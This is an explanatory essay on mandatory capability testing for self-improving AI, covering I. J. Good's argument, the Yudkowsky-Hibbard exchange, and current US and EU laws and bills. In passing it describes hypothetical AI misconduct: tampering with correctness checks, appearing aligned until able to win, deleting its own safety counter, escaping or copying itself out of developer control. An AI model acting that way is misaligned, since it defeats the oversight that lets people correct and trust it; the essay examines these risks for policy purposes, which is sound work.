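# Should Capability Tests Be Mandatory Before Deploying an AI That Might Improve Itself?

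## What is being proposed, and where did the idea come from?

A capability test is a standard set of tasks that measures what an AI system can do. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, already run many such tests. The proposal would make some of these tests mandatory for models good enough at AI research that they might help build their own successors. The strictest versions would bar a developer from using such a model until a regulator had accepted its test results, while the mildest would only require the developer to publish them.

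Supporters fear that a system able to improve AI could start a series of improvements too fast for people to follow, a fear that long predates any machine that could justify it.

### Good's argument

In 1951, the computing pioneer Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). In 1959, I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing, described how this could happen, and in 1965 he gave the best-known version of the argument (reprinted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion"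 would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's premises imply a better machine, and perhaps a long series of them, but they don't establish how quickly these would arrive, so an intelligence explosion does not "unquestionably" follow. There would be an explosion if the first redesign took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, because the total time (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...) would never exceed two years, however many redesigns there were. But if each successor worked twice as fast on a problem twice as hard, because the easy gains had already been made, every redesign would take a year, indefinitely. Both cases fit the premises. Which is closer to the truth depends on how quickly the problem gets harder, and on things that clever design may not speed up much, such as the supply of chips and electricity.

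Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Gizmodo quotes his condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control, but many retellings omit it. Good also declined to guess what principles later machines would use, since other machines would design them. Anyone hoping to test those later machines doesn't know those principles either.

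I. J. Good described a machine better than everyone at every intellectual task. Current proposals set a much lower threshold, because a model could speed up AI research even if it were poor at most other things.

### One name for three processes

People use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" loosely, and the case for a test changes with the meaning.

Sometimes self-improvement means improving the software around a model while its parameters stay the same. Engineers, or the model itself, improve the prompts, the memory, the programs the model can call, and the way it splits a job into parts and hands them to copies of itself. The system can then do things in June that it failed at in January. This happens all the time and costs little. It also makes testing difficult, because a score describes a model together with its tools, and the tools keep changing after the test.

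Self-improvement sometimes means that AI helps build the next model. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop on this subject, held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. It separates the work of research scientists (forming hypotheses, designing experiments, deciding which ones get computing power) from that of research engineers (writing the code, fixing crashes, assembling data), and finds AI most useful for the engineering. One participant from a frontier company said he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built alone.

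In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that Claude, the company's model, had written more than 80% of the company's merged code. They also describe a research project that Claude agents ran on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. Humans still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

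In the remaining meaning, AI systems build more capable successors, which do the same in turn, with little or no human work. Strictly speaking, only this is recursive self-improvement. Anthropic similarly defines the term as a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". The company says AI systems still lack judgement about which goals to pursue. Salvaggio, who is far more sceptical of the idea, points to the same gap. He recounts an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave models the questions behind unpublished human papers and had human researchers grade the attempts. The models coped with the engineering but kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed. Salvaggio takes this as a sign that a closed loop would feed on its own output and stall. He may be right, but the result may also reflect only the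 limits of the models available that summer.

Governments' reasons for taking an interest in the partial version don't depend on settling that question. Toner and colleagues warn that with every step of automation, people understand and control less of the research and have less time to react to its results. The workshop's participants split over whether progress would accelerate sharply or level off, though they broadly agreed that an explosion was possible and worth preparing for.

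### What a test measures, and when

A capability test measures what an AI system can do, while an alignment test examines whether it behaves as its developers intend, including when it could do otherwise. In one capability test, Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. The average result rose from about three times the starting speed in May 2025 to about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach four times the starting speed. An alignment test might use the same code but leave the correctness checks unprotected, to see whether the model tampers with them.

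A high score on a test for dangerous capabilities is a warning, so "passing" usually means scoring below a threshold, unlike in an ordinary exam. The threshold is the level of measured capability at which a duty or safeguard begins to apply. A model above it is not necessarily unsafe, since it may be very capable and entirely well behaved. But a regulator who relies only on capability tests cannot distinguish that model from an equally capable one that is not well behaved.

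"Deployment" is also ambiguous. It can mean public release, which is making a model available to customers or publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the model. It can also mean internal deployment, which is use inside the company that made the model, before or without any release. Most products pose little danger to the public before release, but a model that does AI research does its most consequential work inside the company. Toner and colleagues found that companies often use new models for AI research before releasing them.

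Outsiders mostly have to infer when a company starts using a new model internally. Daily AI spending per researcher at OpenAI stayed around $150 into July 2026, then climbed to roughly $600 by late August. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, guessed that staff had gained access in late July to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Other things can also push up spending, but the public generally knows little more than this about internal use. A law that requires tests "before deployment" has to specify whether it means before internal use or before public release.

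### How strong a requirement?

"Mandatory testing" can mean anything from a duty to publish test scores to a licensing system. We can distinguish four strengths of requirement, which differ mainly in who makes which decisions.

| Requirement | Who chooses the tests | Who runs them | Who can stop deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish your own results | The developer | The developer | Only the developer |
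| Test to a common standard | A regulator or standards body | The developer | Only the developer |
| Submit to an outside tester who cannot block | The tester or a standards body | The tester | Only the developer |
| Obtain approval before use | The regulator | The developer or an outside tester | The regulator |

Publishing test results takes little effort, but it leaves a developer free to pick flattering tests. A common standard removes that freedom and makes companies' results comparable, but the developer still controls elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability with prompts, tools or further training. A company that wants a low score can put little effort into elicitation. An outside tester doesn't have that motive, but if the tester cannot block deployment, a bad result can have an effect only through publicity or through someone else with the power to act on it.

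Requiring approval before use closes that last gap but makes mistakes much more harmful. A false alarm, which flags a safe system as dangerous, causes the developer some embarrassment under a publication rule, but under an approval rule it keeps a useful system out of use. A false pass, which clears a dangerous system, also does more damage when it comes with official approval. The same doubts about the tests can therefore be a coherent reason to favour compulsory publication and oppose compulsory approval. The early transparency laws that Toner and colleagues looked at in January 2026 were near the weak end of this range, and none focused on the automation of AI research.

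### Yudkowsky against Hibbard

The argument over whether the state should be involved began well before there was anything to test. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out a design for AI that would benefit people and continue to do so however intelligent it became. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), took seriously the chance of a "hard takeoff", a very fast jump from modest to superhuman ability. He used Eurisko, an early program by Douglas Lenat that improved its own rules of thumb, as an example of how not to proceed. Yudkowsky complained that the only safeguard when Lenat switched it on was that a takeoff happened to be impossible. By contrast, the physicists of the Manhattan Project had at least written a paper on whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

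Yudkowsky's remedy, in section 5.8, was an "improvements counter". Suppose a self-improving program normally makes 1,000 improvements a day, and its programmers sign off on them each evening. If 50,000 accumulate without a signature, the program stops trying to improve itself. If the count still reaches 51,000, it saves its state and shuts down. The check runs at every improvement because "a lot can happen in an hour". Yudkowsky expected almost every alert to be a false alarm about takeoff, but thought the programmers should want to be present anyway. He acknowledged that the counter would miss a takeoff made of a few very large improvements, and that a program mature enough to read its own code might delete the counter as a bug. He still recommended it for every recursively self-improving system.

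Yudkowsky favoured the counter but opposed regulation, and the heading of Section 6.2.1 is "Regulation" followed by a minus sign. He argued that the most advanced projects would tend to have the ablest researchers, and that a committee would impose on them whatever sounded plausible, most likely some "unbreakable" restraint based on a misunderstanding of the problem. In his view, a review board could do good only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, and that good had to outweigh the disruption to all the others. Most fundamentally, he did not believe anyone could write a law that would guarantee a safe AI if obeyed and that would also let a court check whether it had been obeyed. Programmers forced to write modular code without understanding it, for example, would produce code that only looked modular. He thought lists of test problems and performance metrics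 might be valuable, but "it can't be the sole tool", so he preferred informal pressure from people free to use their judgement.

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued that the guidelines were naive about power. He expected the organisations that own the largest computers to decide what the most powerful AIs pursue, whatever individual researchers wanted. Companies would choose profit, and governments would choose political and military power. Hibbard thought that only a public movement could force these organisations to serve everyone else, and that it would need an agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules, much as the state already restrains makers of dangerous cars and chemicals.

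Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied the next day that Hibbard had the wrong danger in mind. He argued that few people want to destroy the world and that the problem was "people doing it by accident". He said no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to have written them. He also denied that government workers could look at an AI design and tell whether it was safe. Hibbard answered that the public expects the officials who oversee nuclear plants to make this same kind of judgment.

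Yudkowsky then asked for one specific, enforceable rule that would improve the odds, which he said no advocate of regulation had yet been able to name. Hibbard produced a draft on 29 May 2003. Under his rule, any machine that learns and can perform at least N operations per second, with N perhaps 10^15, must start with human happiness as the only thing it learns to seek. Software trained to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language would judge whether people were happy. Under the strict version, only a government project could build such machines. A looser version would license private projects, with inspectors inside the design teams and the burden of proof on the designers. Hibbard's own list of "wild cards" included a project that reached human-level intelligence with far less computing power and so fell below the threshold.

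In a passage Hibbard quotes in a message of 30 May, Yudkowsky responded that a machine could satisfy this rule by filling the world with tiny smiling mannequins. Worse, the rule would "appear to work" until the machine had the power to do so and expected to win, so an inspector would see the machine behave well and approve it. Hibbard replied that any truly intelligent system would learn that happiness means family, freedom and meaningful work. This reply assumes what an inspector would need to establish, and Yudkowsky had much the stronger argument on this point.

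Hibbard was right about who would own the technology. Very wealthy organisations own the most advanced AI, and one of them, Anthropic, was worth almost $1 trillion in June 2026 according to Fortune (2026). Informal pressure, which Yudkowsky preferred, could do little against a rich and careless project. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) was still asking how a safe design would prevail without government unless its inventors finished first.

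Neither Yudkowsky nor Hibbard proposed a capability test. Yudkowsky's counter tracks the rate of change, and Hibbard's rule is based on hardware and goals. But a mandatory capability test reasonably meets half of Yudkowsky's demand, because a court can check whether a company ran a set of tasks and what the scores were. Obeying the law would not guarantee a safe AI, though hardly any safety law for cars or chemicals offers a guarantee either.

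Whether half is enough depends on three questions, all already present in 2003. One is whether a test can measure the right thing. In a message of 26 May, Hibbard trusted regulators to understand designs because designers would have to satisfy those regulators. Salvaggio objects that current tests favour tasks with answers a computer can check, which leaves out much of research.

Another question is whether a test can come in time. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who joined the exchange, said that regulation and peer review might be relevant if machine intelligence arrives gradually, but that a sudden takeoff would not offer the same safeguards. Hibbard agreed that in a fast enough takeoff regulation "will be too late", but he expected years or decades of warning. He thought that regulating AI research in 2003 would be counter-productive.

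The last question is whether a test's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, including the risk of slowing careful developers while careless ones continue. Hibbard expected outlaw projects to be at a greater disadvantage than compliant ones, since they would have to hide their computers and staff. Yudkowsky had worried about rivals catching up, and wrote that any pause for checking must be short compared with the careful project's lead.

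## What do current laws and bills require?

As of December 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union requires a developer to pass a capability test before it uses a model that could speed up AI research. The laws in force mostly require developers to write down how they check for catastrophic risks, follow what they wrote, and publish some of it. Proposals in the US Congress go further, and some would let officials stop a release.

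Most of these texts use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model, to determine which models they cover. The usual American threshold is 10^26 operations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and codes by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that the research group Epoch AI was tracking only three models above that threshold in May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. The count leaves out Anthropic's Mythos, which reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own and whose restricted release in April 2026 alarmed the White House. Mythos may well be above the threshold too, since outsiders can only estimate training compute from what companies disclose. A regulator could demand the real figure, but it would show only how much computing went into training, not what the model can do.

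In the table, CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models.

| Law or proposal | Systems covered | Who tests | Does internal use count? | Is self-improvement named? | Can officials block release? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force) | Models from 10^25 operations, plus any the AI Office designates | Developer; outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | Duties fall on companies that market a model in the EU | Yes, in the Code | Not in advance, but the Commission can require withdrawal | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
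| California SB 53 (in force); New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | In California and New York, models above 10^26 operations from developers with over $500 million in revenue; Illinois is similar | Developer; Illinois adds yearly outside audits from 2028 | Yes in California, through risk summaries sent to the state | No, but all three cover loss of control | No | Up to $1 million per violation in California and for a first violation in New York |
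| CAISI agreements and Executive Order 14409 (in effect, voluntary) | Models from companies that take part; the order concerns cyber capabilities | CAISI and other federal agencies | No | No | No | None |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill, 2025) | Models above a compute threshold | Department of Energy | No | Yes, in its definition of superintelligence | Only if the developer refuses to take part | At least $1 million a day |
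| FRONTIER Act (bill, July 2026) | Models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for bigger developers | Developer, plus private verifiers with a federal licence | Yes | No, but it covers loss of control | Yes, in an emergency | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| Senate draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar (unpublished) | The most advanced models | In dispute | Unpublished | Unpublished | Yes, subject to challenge in court | Unpublished |
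| Cantwell's principles (October 2026, no bill text) | Frontier models, including open-source ones | Government and outside groups | Unspecified | Yes | Undecided | Undecided |

### The laws already on the books

The European Union's rules cover the most models. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers to evaluate any model trained with at least 10^25 operations, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. The EU's AI Office can apply the same requirements to a smaller model that it considers dangerous enough.

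The Act lets developers run the evaluation themselves. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how to comply, is stricter. Companies that sign it agree to use outside evaluators unless the new model is similar to one they already consider safe, or unless they can't find anyone qualified. Industry objected that this went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The exception for similar models still lets them do some of that, because they decide whether two models are similar in the ways that matter, which is much of what an evaluation is supposed to find out.

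Unlike the American state laws, the Code also lists self-improvement and the automation of AI research among the capabilities a developer should consider. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, a power the American states lack, and Article 101 provides for fines. A company still doesn't need anyone's approval before releasing a model.

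In the United States, California's SB 53 became the template for other state laws. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework stating which risks they look for, what level of capability they treat as dangerous and what they will do at that level. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any catastrophic risk they find in their internal use of models. According to *New York RAISE Act*, by the news site The Paypers (2026), SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the date for the New York and Illinois laws is January 2027. Developers have 15 days to report a serious incident in California and 72 hours in New York. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers.

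All three state laws cover loss of control, in which a model escapes the control of its developer or user. But they count a risk as catastrophic only if it could lead to something like 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Tripling the speed of a company's research doesn't by itself cause harm on that scale, so the developer of a model that did this could honestly report that it had found no catastrophic risk. SB 53 also doesn't require a company to report how much of its research is done by AI.

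That gap matters because the main defence of SB 53 is that it produces evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, says policymakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, and may expose society to serious harm if they wait. A disclosure law is a sensible response when nobody knows which tests to require, but it only helps with self-improvement if companies have to disclose information relevant to it. *Trust but Verify* lists that problem among the work California still has to do.

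California's SB 1047 would have put duties on developers, operators of computing clusters and auditors, and would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing in part that a rule covering only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security" about smaller ones. A year later he signed SB 53, whose main duties apply only to large models from companies with more than $500 million in revenue. SB 53 therefore has the weakness Newsom objected to, perhaps to a greater degree. It differs from SB 1047 mainly in requiring much less of companies.

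State proposals to require outside testing have generally struggled. According to CSIS, the first version of New York's RAISE Act required developers to hire third-party evaluators, but that requirement met fierce opposition and was removed before the governor signed the bill. California legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. On outside testing, both laws now require developers only to disclose whether they used an outside party. Illinois kept its audit requirement, and a Michigan bill would also require audits.

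California's SB 813 would create a process for designating organisations qualified to assess AI risks. By 9 September 2026, the legislature had passed the bill and it was on its way to Governor Newsom. OpenAI's global affairs chief endorsed it that day in Lehane (2026), *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

### Voluntary tests, and one order that wasn't

The federal government tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements for evaluation before release, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in 2026.

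After the alarm over Mythos, the White House briefly considered stricter rules. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, described a process in which companies would release models only after proving them safe. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, is much milder. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to set the level of cyber capability at which the order covers a model. Developers of covered models can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. A May draft had allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The administration has since settled the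 details of the voluntary framework, according to Enterprise DNA (2026), a technology training company.

The order also states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Because it concerns only cyber capabilities, it would miss a model that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at hacking. Such a model may not exist, since one good enough to automate research is probably good enough at code to be covered. But the government would then be testing its cyber capabilities rather than its ability to do AI research.

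Ten days later, on 12 June, the same administration used export controls to block non-US citizens from Mythos and from Anthropic's newly released Fable. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes this as the first time the government had ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model. The newsletter argues that a government willing to block a model over hacking could also forbid companies from fully automating AI development. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) says it is hard to find a coherent strategy behind the administration's use of such drastic powers.

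In June 2026 the government had no testing law but intervened anyway, with a tool meant for foreign trade. This weakens the common assumption among opponents of compulsory testing that the government will leave releases alone if no law requires tests. A statute that specified which findings justify blocking a release, how long a block can last, and who hears the appeal might give a developer more protection than the developer had under the export directive.

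### The bills in Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is the oldest of the bills and the closest to a compulsory capability test. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed it in September 2025. Developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department would have 90 days to set up the programme, which would offer both standardised and classified tests, according to the summary in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

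Under the bill, a developer can't release a model without taking part in the test, but there is no pass mark. A worrying result wouldn't automatically block release, though the government would know about it. Internal use doesn't trigger the test, so a company could use a model for its own research for as long as it liked before submitting it. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

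In the House, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, began with a 269-page discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks covering, among other things, how they manage risk from internal use, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that safety groups immediately opposed its three-year ban on state laws about AI development. The draft led to a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced with four colleagues on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the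 bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on its risks by the day of release. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. Every three months, it must send the government a summary of the risks from internal use. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must hire an independent verification organisation, which is a federally licensed private body.

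The auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, while the verifier assesses whether the framework is good enough for both internal use and release. The verifier must report at least every six months, but the bill does not require a company to hold back a new model until the verifier has reviewed it.

A company must reduce catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk that remains. Both the benefits and the risks are guesses, so a court would find it much harder to judge whether the prospect of new medicines outweighs a small chance of disaster than to check a test score. A company with a very promising model could also use this standard to justify a great deal of risk.

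The FRONTIER Act would separately give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds, which looks like a response to the events of June.

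The summary does not mention self-improvement. To use this power against runaway self-improvement, the secretary would have to show a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, such as a model evading its developer's control. The secretary could plausibly show that risk for a model caught trying to escape. Showing it would be difficult for a model that had behaved well so far but was improving its successors faster than anyone could check them, because there would be no incident to cite.

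Another weakness of the bill is that the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, may raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them. If algorithms improve until a model trained with 10^25 operations can do what once took 10^26, the bill won't cover the smaller model. Hibbard worried about this in 2003, and self-improving AI makes it more likely because such an AI would produce better algorithms. The European AI Office is better able to handle this problem because it can designate smaller models.

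John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been drafting a bill that would give the government a broader power to block the release of some models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The bill would also put a "duty of care" on developers, a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophes. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) takes these terms from a Reuters report based on unnamed aides and a lobbyist, and no text was public by mid-September. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the negotiators also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. The talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold,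 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, stayed out of those talks and published six principles on 7 October. She wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to set safety standards for frontier models, and the government and outside groups to test the models continuously. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes a passage that calls for closer review of systems "capable of self-improvement that may bypass safety controls". Developers would also have to report "unsafe recursive self-improvement", which Roll Call describes as a model developing itself or other models without human instruction.

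This proposal targets self-improvement more directly than any other American proposal here, but the last phrase of its definition would need revision. AI agents at frontier companies do research because people instruct them to. If human instruction is enough to take a case outside the definition, a company that told a thousand agents to build the next model and left them unsupervised would have nothing to report. A workable rule would have to depend on how much of the work people actually supervise.

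Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, 2026), so Cantwell may return as chair of the committee. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Who should test, and who may block?

All these proposals must specify who examines a model and what happens if the examiner finds the result unacceptable. The companies disagree about both.

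OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day of the executive order, proposes a mandatory CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release. CAISI would test the model and its safeguards and recommend changes, but could not approve or block the release. The developer would make that decision and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

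The case for leaving out a veto is reasonable. CAISI is young, and an understaffed agency with a veto could hold up useful models for no good reason. Publication also puts some pressure on companies, because one that releases a model against CAISI's written advice will have a lot to explain if something goes wrong.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a policy think tank, replied with a line-by-line commentary, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Its main objection is that the gate binds only as far as CAISI has the capacity to keep up. Because there is a deadline and no veto, a slow evaluation would have the same effect as none. The commentary also points out that there are no agreed ways to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and that OpenAI would have CAISI develop them later with the companies it will be measuring.

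The objection about capacity seems right. The Great American AI Act draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). A company that just qualifies as "very large" under the FRONTIER Act spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI development, so the whole agency's budget would be about 3% of that. CAISI wouldn't need to match company spending, since testing costs far less than building, but it would have to evaluate every major release from several companies on a deadline, using tests that don't exist yet.

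A veto wouldn't fix this, because a shortage of testers does harm with or without one. If developers need approval before releasing a model, the shortage delays every release, including harmless ones. If they can go ahead once a deadline passes, the shortage lets dangerous models through, and developers have an incentive to submit complicated models late so that time runs out. A legislature could ease this tradeoff by letting CAISI extend the deadline for a model whose early results look bad, but OpenAI's blueprint has no such provision.

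OpenAI's evaluation is also poorly timed for a system that might improve itself, because it happens before public release and doesn't cover the months of internal use beforehand. Under a separate part of the blueprint, CAISI-certified assessors would periodically examine highly capable internal deployments and measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI thinks may become the defining problem of the coming decade. These assessments would inform policymakers but wouldn't stop anything either. By September, Lehane was calling for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and said that OpenAI had added a compulsory alignment check before wider internal use of its Astra model.

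Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, takes a different approach. It names automated research and development as one of four risks that developers should have to test for, but only where it could make biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control worse. Developers would test their own models, and an independent evaluator would then get access to the most capable ones and publish a review. Anthropic thinks there should ultimately be some way to block or deter dangerous releases, and offers several options without choosing among them. Under one option, a government agency could fine a company or prohibit further releases, but only for specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on the basis of its own opinion of the danger.

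Limiting the agency in this way would protect companies from an official with a grudge. It would also give much of the power to the evaluator, because the agency couldn't treat a model as dangerous without the evaluator's finding. Companies would normally choose and pay their own evaluators. Anthropic recognises the danger that they will choose the most lenient one, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. The FRONTIER Act relies on licensing instead. A verifier can lose its licence if models it has passed turn out to be inadequately safe, but nobody can sue it over a catastrophe except for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct. That immunity may be necessary to get anyone to take the job, but it makes losing the licence almost the only penalty for a careless verifier.

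The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government testers might be better than private ones, because with roughly five frontier companies, a single public team could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. Klobuchar wants to require developers to work with government experts, while Cruz has spoken of "independent judges". One advantage of private testers is that they are independent of the government. This became clearer in June 2026 when, days after the executive order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, as the Center for AI Safety noted. A system that relies on publicity fails if the administration doesn't want results published. A law could reduce this risk by requiring publication, as OpenAI's blueprint would, or by using both kinds of tester.

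Any law Congress passes may also replace the state laws. OpenAI wants federal rules to override them, and the FRONTIER Act would do so for transparency, audits and incident reports. The Senate rejected a blunter approach in July 2025, voting 99 to 1 against a ten-year pause on state AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft Great American AI Act would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum. Anthropic would accept an override only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework.

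The Institute for Security and Technology is more worried about timing, since Congress can override a state law in a day but will need years to build tests and train assessors. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, large developers would have a year from enactment to publish their frameworks, and very large ones would have a year after the first suitable licence is issued to hire a verifier. The sponsors' summary gives no later start date for overriding state law. If the override took effect at once, companies could go up to a year with SB 53 displaced and no federal framework rule in force.

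## Why test before release instead of acting after harm?

Most products go on sale without anyone's permission. If a toaster starts fires, its buyers sue, a regulator orders a recall, and other manufacturers become more careful. Anyone who wants mandatory tests before release has to explain why this isn't enough for AI. Supporters usually give four reasons: some of the harm would be irreversible, it would fall on people who never dealt with the developer, no developer could pay for the worst of it, and a company that tests when its rivals don't would lose ground to them.

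### The premises, and which of them need speed

The main reason to test before release is that some releases cannot be reversed. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018, revised 2021) recounts how the US Federal Aviation Administration approved Boeing's 737 MAX after less than two years of tests, and how the government grounded it after two crashes. Grounding the planes could not undo the deaths, but it did stop the flights. Nobody can withdraw an AI model this way once its weights are public, because anyone may have kept a copy. A model that had copied itself out of its developer's control would be just as hard to recall. However, a model that runs only on its developer's servers is easier to recall than an aircraft, since the company can switch it off.

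Self-improvement could make even that model hard to recall. If a model with a hidden flaw writes the code and training data for its successor, the flaw could carry over, and switching off the original would not fix the successor. If each generation takes a year, engineers have a decent chance of finding the flaw and retraining from a version without it. If each takes a week, several flawed generations may be in use before anyone notices. This part of the irreversibility argument applies only if self-improvement is fast, while the part about published weights applies at any speed.

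Harm to outsiders doesn't depend on speed either. A hospital that buys bad software can demand its money back, but people who lose power because someone else's model attacked the grid have no contract with the developer, so the model's price doesn't reflect the risk to them.

How much a developer can pay depends on the size of the harm. At $10 million per death, roughly the figure US agencies have used when weighing safety rules, 100,000 deaths would cost $1 trillion, about as much as Anthropic was worth in June 2026. The company could actually pay much less, because investors wouldn't value it at $1 trillion if its product had just killed thousands of people.

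Competition can discourage companies from testing voluntarily. Suppose two companies will each have a model ready in June, and a proper test takes two months. If only one tests, it releases two months after its rival. If the law requires both to test, both release in August and neither loses its position. Each might prefer this to a world without tests, but still skip a voluntary test when it can't trust the other to test. In an ordinary market, the company that tests alone loses two months of sales. If the models also speed up research on their successors, its rival's lead may grow during those months, so fast self-improvement makes skipping the test much more tempting.

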